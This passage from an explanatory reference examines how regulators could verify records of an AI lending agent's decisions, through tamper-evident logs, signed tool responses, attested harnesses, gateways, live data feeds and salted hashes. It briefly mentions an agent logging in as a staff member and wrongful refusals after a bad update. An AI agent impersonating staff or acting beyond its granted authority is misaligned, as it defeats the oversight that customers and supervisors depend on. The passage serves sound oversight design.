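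But the harm has already happened. The customer may get the loan six months later, but not the car or house that someone else has since bought. Misra's conviction stood for more than ten years. Agents also work quickly. The lending agent makes 100,000 decisions a year, or about 50,000 in the six months before the inspector arrives. If a bad update causes wrongful refusals in 2% of those decisions, 1,000 people will have been wrongly refused by then.

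Evidence disappears over the same period. The vendor may have retired the model, and a firm that keeps its logs only for the EU's six-month minimum may have started deleting them. Some harm also goes unnoticed until after the records are gone. For example, customers may not learn that a whole neighbourhood had trouble getting loans until researchers compare several years of data.

Regulators also need people who can read this material. An inspector of the lending agent might have to check signatures, read the harness's code, judge an attestation and design reruns of a model. Staff from two large US agencies took nearly five months to explain one afternoon's trading. In April 2025 the CFPB, which enforces fair-lending rules at large US banks, sent layoff notices to roughly 1,500 of its 1,700 employees, and the cuts led to a long court fight. An agency that loses most of its employees can't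 review many agents, though total staff numbers are only a rough guide to technical skill.

Regulators may also lack the legal authority to examine all the relevant records. In May 2025 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the supervisor of US credit unions had no authority to examine credit unions' technology vendors. It also found the supervisor's guidance on managing model risks too limited in scope and detail. If a credit union used a lending agent built on a vendor's model, the inspector could demand the credit union's logs but would need the vendor's cooperation to see the vendor's records or rerun the model.

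## What a regulator could require, and at what cost

An inspector can check only what the bank recorded at the time, so a regulator must decide in advance how much proof to demand. The table sets out four possible levels, each of which includes those above it. The levels are original to this reference, and no regulator has adopted them.

| Level | Authentic? | Unchanged? | Complete? | Authorised? | True? |
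|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The bank's own logs | Bank's word | Bank's word | Bank's word | Bank's word | No |
| 2. An outside keeper holds hashes of the logs | Bank's word | Yes, since the bank lodged the hash | Reveals later deletions | Shows that the grant was on record before the refusal | No |
| 3. Outside services sign their responses and keep matching records | Yes, for those services | Yes, since the service signed | Also reveals missing calls to those services | Shows which credential the agent used | No, but shows who made the error |
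| 4. The harness runs as attested software | As in level 3 | As in level 3 | Covers every call that passes through the harness | Shows which rules the harness enforced | No |

If the bank is honest, its own logs can answer most of the inspector's questions about the refused loan. They would show both income figures, the lending policy and the limit on the agent's authority. Firms already have to keep much of this information, so the extra cost is mostly storage. But the inspector can't tell whether the bank has rewritten its logs.

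The second level stops the bank from rewriting the file after the customer complains. It also needs little storage. One 32-byte hash a minute comes to about 17 MB a year, so the hashes from 5,000 banks would take up 84 GB, which fits on a phone. A regulator could therefore hold them itself rather than rely on a keeper that the banks pay. No other company has to cooperate, and the bank doesn't have to change its agent. However, the bank could still log a false figure in the first place.

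At the third level, an inspector could catch a bank that changed the customer's debts from $1,400 to $1,700 before logging them, or left one of two payroll queries out of the log. The inspector could pick 200 refusals and ask the credit bureau and the payroll service for their own records of the calls made in those cases. Both companies would have to change their systems, and the bank may have to pay them to do it.

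Attested software also lets the inspector find out whether the bank used an old draft of the agent's instructions. The main cost is probably staff time rather than slower computing, because someone has to read the harness's code each time it changes. A bank that updates its harness every two weeks would need 26 reviews a year.

A regulator can require different levels of evidence for different inputs and actions. *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (2026), the first version of Kühlewind and Birkholz's draft, lets an auditing system use attestation, an outside log, both or neither, depending on how strong the evidence has to be. A bank might need signed responses for income and debts but only its own log for a postcode lookup.

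### What official bodies and researchers have proposed

In June 2026 the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of financial authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions, published 12 draft practices for financial firms that use AI. They cover governance, the development and use of AI systems, and risks from cyberattacks and outside suppliers. The FSB does not intend them to be an international standard or to prescribe one approach (FSB, 2026), but the law firm Skadden expected them to influence supervisors (*The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption*, 2026).

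VeriLinkOS's *Response to Consultation* quotes two of the FSB's draft practices, which mention "tamper-evident records" and "audit trails of agent transactions". VeriLinkOS, a technology vendor, objects that a regulator can't verify a log without trusting the firm that produced it. "Tamper-evident" would mean much more if the FSB specified who must be able to detect the tampering.

More than 120 organisations and individuals responded, according to the FSB's list of responses (2026). The Global Financial Markets Association, which represents large financial firms, asked in its *Response to Consultation* for the final version to stay "principles-based, proportionate, and technology-neutral". The final version, which the FSB published in October, says firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask a human for approval, according to The Express Tribune's *Global financial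 watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026).

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is doing the main work, though its technical guidance is mostly voluntary for private firms. It launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 (National Law Review, *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative*, 2026). That month, Booth, Fisher and colleagues proposed a NIST project on how firms should identify agents and control what they may do, in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026). They asked how agents could log their actions "in a tamper-proof and verifiable manner" and how to tie each action to a person's authorisation. They also want to track where prompts and data came from.

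The project covers only agents inside an organisation that controls both the agents and the systems they use, and excludes agents from untrusted outsiders. It would therefore help the bank stop its agent from logging in as Ortiz, but is less suited to an inspector who distrusts the bank. The planned result is a practice guide with worked examples that use commercial products.

The proposal drew more than 600 formal responses (Galluzzo, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, 2026). NIST has published a summary of them and is still taking comments, according to NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, which uses "SI" (super intelligence) for "AI". In a separate NIST inquiry on agent security, companies such as Okta and Twilio asked for every agent to have its own identity. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026)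 found a consensus that NIST's existing identity guidelines are the right foundation but incomplete for agents.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published the voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. The authority asks firms to limit an agent's tools and powers before using it, make people accountable for it, set points at which a human must approve its actions, test and monitor it, and inform its users. For the lending agent, this would mean narrow permissions and a named person at the bank responsible for refusals. The framework relies mainly on the firm's own controls, so the evidence it would give an inspector is roughly that of the first level.

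Some academic proposals go beyond the individual firm. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes identifiers for agents, real-time monitoring and activity logs, and considers how companies that supply computing power or tools could provide information about agents that people run themselves. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2025) proposes shared systems outside the agents, including certificates about an agent's behaviour, channels for reporting incidents, and ways to undo an agent's actions.

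### Checks before an action takes effect

A regulator could also require the bank to stop a bad decision before it reaches the customer. *Response to Consultation*, Erik P's individual submission to the FSB, compares this to a cash machine. A Citibank customer can withdraw $200 from a Bank of America machine on a Saturday because the banks check the card, the PIN and the account before any cash comes out, then settle the payment between themselves on Monday.

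Erik P's rule for agents is "no credential, no action". A gateway between the agent and its tools checks the agent's identity and permissions, who is responsible for it, and whether its setup still matches the approved one. The credential contains a hash of that setup, so adding a tool invalidates the credential, as with Zhou's certificates. The gateway signs a receipt for each action and each denial.

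This resembles Rhodes and Kang's gateway, but Erik P also wants to check consent at the moment of use. If the customer withdraws the application at 10:02, the gateway would stop a credit inquiry at 10:03. A log would only show afterwards that the inquiry shouldn't have happened.

A bank that runs its own gateway can bypass it, as with Rhodes and Kang's design. If the bank rents its model, the hash can cover only the version name, not the weights. If the gateway breaks down, Erik P would block financial actions, let low-risk reversible ones continue briefly on an earlier approval, and put physical machines into a safe state without an abrupt shutdown. Erik P has applied for patents in related areas and so may benefit if regulators adopt such a system.

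A gateway can't determine which income figure is true, so some cases have to go to a person. Suppose 3% of applications meet the earlier trigger, a difference of more than 10% between two income figures. Ortiz would get about 12 cases each working day and have 40 minutes for each, which is manageable. Many more triggers could lead to the "consent fatigue" that NIST's *Back to the Future* warns of, in which people who get too many requests start clicking "allow" without reading them. Attackers already exploit this by sending someone login prompts until the person accepts one.

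A delay is another simple safeguard. Since Regulation B generally gives a lender 30 days to answer an application, the bank could hold each refusal overnight while a separate program recalculated all of the day's decisions, then correct any errors before sending the letters. This wouldn't work for a stock trade or an urgent payment.

The bank must also be able to stop the agent altogether. Stephen T, another individual respondent, quotes the FSB's draft as saying that overriding or remedying agents' actions "can be difficult or impossible", and asks for tested deactivation so that an examiner can check that the off switch works.

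### Live data and resident inspectors

Supervisors can watch a firm's decisions as they happen if the firm sends them data continuously. Rwanda's central bank, for example, has collected data directly from banks' systems every day, and from mobile-money companies as often as every 15 minutes.

Even a daily count of refusals would be useful for the lending agent. Suppose the agent decides 400 applications a day and normally refuses 30% of them, or 120. The daily count would usually vary by chance between about 102 and 138. If a bad update raised the refusal rate to 40%, the agent would refuse about 160 applications, and the supervisor would notice the same day.

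A smaller fault takes longer to notice. If the update wrongly refused another 2% of applicants, that would add eight refusals a day. After *n* days the expected excess is 8*n* and the typical random variation is about 9.2√*n*, so the excess reaches three times the variation after about 12 working days. By then the agent would have wrongly refused 96 people. An inspector who came after six months would find 1,000 wrongful refusals. The calculation assumes the mix of applicants stays the same, so a supervisor would have to rule out other causes, such as a local factory closing.

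A live feed also gives the supervisor its own copy of the log, so if the bank later changes what it sent, the two copies won't match. But a central store of customers' data is a privacy risk. In February 2025 the SEC stopped requiring brokers to report investors' names, addresses and birth years to the Consolidated Audit Trail, partly because of the harm a breach would have caused. A supervisor could start with counts and hashes, and ask for individual files only when something looks wrong.

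Resident inspectors work inside the firm. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, assigns permanent teams to the largest. An inspector at the lending bank could watch the agent run, question the engineers who wrote its instructions, and compare the log with the live system. These checks could reveal events that the bank never records, which are hard to detect from the log. The inspector could also read trade secrets on the premises without taking copies.

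Inspectors can miss things even when they are in the building. OCC examiners were working inside Wells Fargo while its staff opened large numbers of accounts that customers hadn't asked for. The OCC's own review in 2017 found that its examiners had known in early 2010 of 700 whistleblower complaints related to sales incentives and hadn't followed up properly. Resident inspectors can also become too friendly with the people they inspect. There aren't enough of them to cover every bank, since two for each of the more than 4,000 US banks would take over 8,000 people, so resident inspection suits only the largest firms.

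### Erasing data from an append-only log

Logs kept by outside parties conflict with privacy law because those parties never delete anything. Suppose the bank also runs its agent in Ireland. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, customers can ask a firm to erase their data. The bank can refuse while the law requires it to keep the records. Once that requirement ends, it generally has to delete the payslip and the income figures even if nobody asks.

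The usual solution is to put only a hash of the payslip in the log and store the payslip elsewhere. The bank can later delete the payslip and keep the hash, which leaves the chain intact. Kühlewind and Birkholz want future standards to allow logs that hold only hashes, because an outside log may be read by people who were never meant to see the conversation.

The bank can also encrypt each customer's file with a separate key, then delete the key. This is useful for backup copies that are hard to find or change. It works only as long as nobody has another copy of the key or breaks the encryption.

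Emirdag's draft doesn't define a way to erase data and leaves erasure to whoever runs the log, which is a serious gap in a format meant for credit decisions.

#### Why a plain hash hides little

Identity numbers are as easy to guess from a plain hash as salaries are. A nine-digit number, such as a US Social Security number, has at most a billion possible values. A laptop trying 10 million a second would test them all in 100 seconds. A good gaming graphics card can compute more than 10 billion SHA-256 hashes a second, so it would take less than a tenth of a second.

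Emirdag's draft has this weakness. To protect customers, it has the bank replace sensitive fields in a record with "redaction receipts", each containing a plain SHA-256 hash of the original value. Every credit decision must have at least one receipt. If the bank redacted a customer's identity number this way, the log keeper could recover the number almost immediately.

A secret random value, often called a salt, fixes the problem. The bank generates a random value *r* and stores

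*h* = SHA-256(*r* || identity number).

If *r* has 128 random bits, it has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. At 10 billion guesses a second, trying them all for one identity number would take about a billion trillion years. The bank keeps *r* with the customer's file and gives it to the inspector, who can check the hash.

The bank needs a new random value for each record. If it reused one, the same customer would have the same hash every time, and anyone could see which records belonged together. If the reused value leaked, all of the hashes would also become guessable again.

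#### Whether a hash is personal data

The European Data Protection Board, which represents the EU's privacy regulators, published draft guidelines on blockchains in April 2025. The Board says hashes of personal data are generally still personal data, and it prefers firms to keep such data off the chain. It warns that a firm that hasn't planned for erasure may have to delete the whole blockchain.

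The EU's highest court ruled in September 2025 that coded data can be personal for one holder but not for another, depending on whether the holder has a realistic way to identify the person. The case concerned the EU's Single Resolution Board, which deals with failing banks.

A salted hash is therefore personal data for the bank as long as the bank has the file and the random value. It is probably not personal data for a log keeper that has neither. If the bank deletes both, the hash probably stops being personal data for the bank too. A plain hash of an identity number stays personal data for everyone, since anyone can work out the number. These conclusions apply the general test to a new case, and a regulator or court could disagree.

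Erasure also destroys evidence, because once the bank deletes the payslip and the random value, nobody can use the hash to check anything. A bank that expected a lawsuit might welcome a legal reason to delete the file. A regulator could require the bank to log the date and legal basis of each deletion, and to suspend deletion of records for any disputed decision.

### Timing, volume and trade secrets

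A log can reveal information even if every entry is a salted hash. Emirdag's draft leaves the agent's name, the time and the sequence number readable, and warns that an observer could infer how busy the agent is. At six records per loan, a rival bank that saw the lending agent's sequence number rise by 12,000 in a week could work out that the agent had decided about 2,000 applications.

In medicine, the time of a logged action can be sensitive by itself. If a log shows that an agent contacted a psychiatric clinic at 3 p.m., someone who knows which patient had an appointment then may learn something private. Kühlewind and Birkholz note that registration alone reveals that an interaction took place. They suggest using a different identifier with each service, so that two services can't match their records of the same person.

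The bank can hide most of this by submitting a single Merkle root every minute, whether it made 50 decisions or none. An observer would see 32 bytes each time. The bank also has to submit a count of its records so that it can't cut records off the end of its log, but it can submit the count as a salted hash and reveal the number only to the inspector.

Firms also have business reasons for secrecy. If the bank published the rule that income figures may differ by up to 10%, dishonest applicants would overstate their income by 9%. The vendor may not want anyone to see its model's hidden instructions. A supervisor can usually demand such material, and US law lets a bank give its supervisor privileged documents without losing the privilege against others. Deciding what to show customers, courts and other companies is harder.

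Selective disclosure lets a bank reveal some fields of a record without showing the rest. The bank hashes each field with its own random value and combines the hashes in a Merkle tree. It can then show a court the income figure and the time of the decision, and prove that both were in the original record. But a bank that chooses the fields can choose flattering ones, so the inspector or judge should see the full list of field names and decide which ones to open.

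In February 2025 the EU's highest court ruled in the case of an Austrian customer who was refused a mobile phone contract worth about €10 a month because of an automated credit check. It held that the customer was entitled to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. If a company claims that this explanation would expose a trade secret, it must give the information to the privacy regulator or a court, which weighs the customer's interest against the company's. An automated refusal by the bank's Irish agent would probably raise the same issue.

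### The cost to small lenders

Much of the cost doesn't depend on how many loan applications a firm decides. If code reviews, contracts and staff for the highest level cost $600,000 a year, a bank that makes 100,000 decisions a year would pay $6 per decision. A credit union that makes 2,000 would pay $300 per decision, which could be more than it earns on a small loan.

Small lenders might then stop using agents or never start using them. Several small US banks and their trade association responded to the FSB's consultation, so they evidently expect its practices to affect them. The FSB's draft includes examples of how firms can apply the practices in proportion to their size and risks (FSB, 2026, summary).

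A regulator would do better to vary the requirement with the action than to exempt firms on size alone, because a wrongful refusal harms a credit union's customer as much as a large bank's. Erik P proposes three tiers, with the strictest for life-safety systems, critical infrastructure and large-scale finance, and only basic checks for limited, reversible actions. A small lender could lodge a hash every minute at almost no cost, and buy an agent from a supplier that has already paid for the code review.

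### Dependence on a few suppliers

If small lenders buy the same packaged agent, one fault in it could affect hundreds of them at once. The proof also depends on a few companies, because only a few make protected chips and perhaps only a few would run the outside logs.

DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued certificates for websites, including the Dutch government's, is an example of what can happen when such a supplier fails. In 2011 an intruder used its systems to make more than 500 false certificates, including one for Google. Browser makers stopped accepting DigiNotar's certificates, the Dutch government had to take over the company's operations and replace its own certificates, and the company went bankrupt. If the same happened to a log keeper, thousands of banks might be left with receipts that no one trusted.

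A second keeper reduces both this risk and the risk of collusion. The regulator could also keep its own copy of the hashes and require formats that let a bank change keepers without losing its history. Erik P wants open standards for this reason, and warns that closed control over consent and liability would reproduce the danger of concentration "catastrophically at the trust layer".

### Standards that arrive too early

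A rule that specifies a technology can remain in force after the technology is out of date. The SEC began requiring brokers to keep electronic records in write-once form in 1997 and didn't allow an alternative until 2022. A regulator that adopted one of today's draft formats for agents' records might make the same mistake, especially as most of those drafts will change or expire.

Waiting also has a cost, because banks are already building their agents and would have to rebuild them later. Two US industry coalitions recommended that NIST develop standards early and revise them often (Center for Cybersecurity Policy, *Cybersecurity, Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI*).

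A regulator could state the required result in the rule and leave the method to technical standards. The rule could require that "an outsider can confirm, without relying on the firm, that a record hasn't changed since the day of the decision". A bank could meet this with a hash chain, a Merkle tree or a method not yet invented. This wording is technology-neutral, as GFMA wants, but specific enough for an inspector to test. A rule to "keep appropriate audit trails" would also be neutral, but almost any log would satisfy it.

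### Tool providers outside the regulator's reach

The third level depends on companies that the bank's regulator may not supervise. If the payroll service is in another country, the regulator can't order it to sign its responses or keep records of them.

Some financial regulators have direct authority over suppliers. US banking agencies can examine many of the companies that provide services to banks, although the credit union supervisor has no equivalent power. Under DORA, European authorities can directly oversee technology suppliers that they designate as critical to the financial system, and in November 2025 they designated 19. These powers fit large cloud companies much better than a small payroll service or a public website.

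It is more practical to regulate the bank's use of the data. The regulator could prohibit automatic refusals based on an income figure that has no proof of origin. The bank could then find a source that signs its data, notarise the connection or send the case to Ortiz, and providers would have a commercial reason to sign. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest recording when attestation evidence is unavailable. The bank could record missing signatures too, so that an inspector could count how often it relied on unsigned data.

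This works if the bank has a choice of providers. If the only payroll service in a region refused to sign, its customers would wait longer for a loan because of a decision they had no part in.

### False assurance

People may also take good records as a sign of good decisions. Web browsers used to show a padlock next to the address of any site with an encrypted connection. Many people thought this meant the site was honest, but nearly all phishing sites had the padlock too. In a Google study, only 11% of participants understood what the padlock meant, and in 2023 Google removed it from Chrome's address bar.

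A refusal with valid signatures, a log receipt and an attestation could mislead an inspector in the same way. Suppose the bank's policy counts tenants' rent as a debt but not homeowners' similar costs. The agent could apply this policy perfectly 100,000 times, and every record would pass every check.

Devin's *Response to the Financial Stability Board consultation* warns that a model's written reasoning, nominal human review and monitoring by another AI system can also give false assurance. It proposes demanding evidence about the individual decision, including what the human reviewer based the approval on.

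That remedy would help with a careless reviewer but not with the policy on rent, because a careful reviewer would apply the policy too. To find the policy's fault, the inspector has to read it and compare how the agent treats tenants and home owners with similar finances. A regulator that requires more proof about records should also budget for this testing. Otherwise, an inspection team with 200 hours for a bank could easily spend them all checking signatures and attestations without reading the lending policy.
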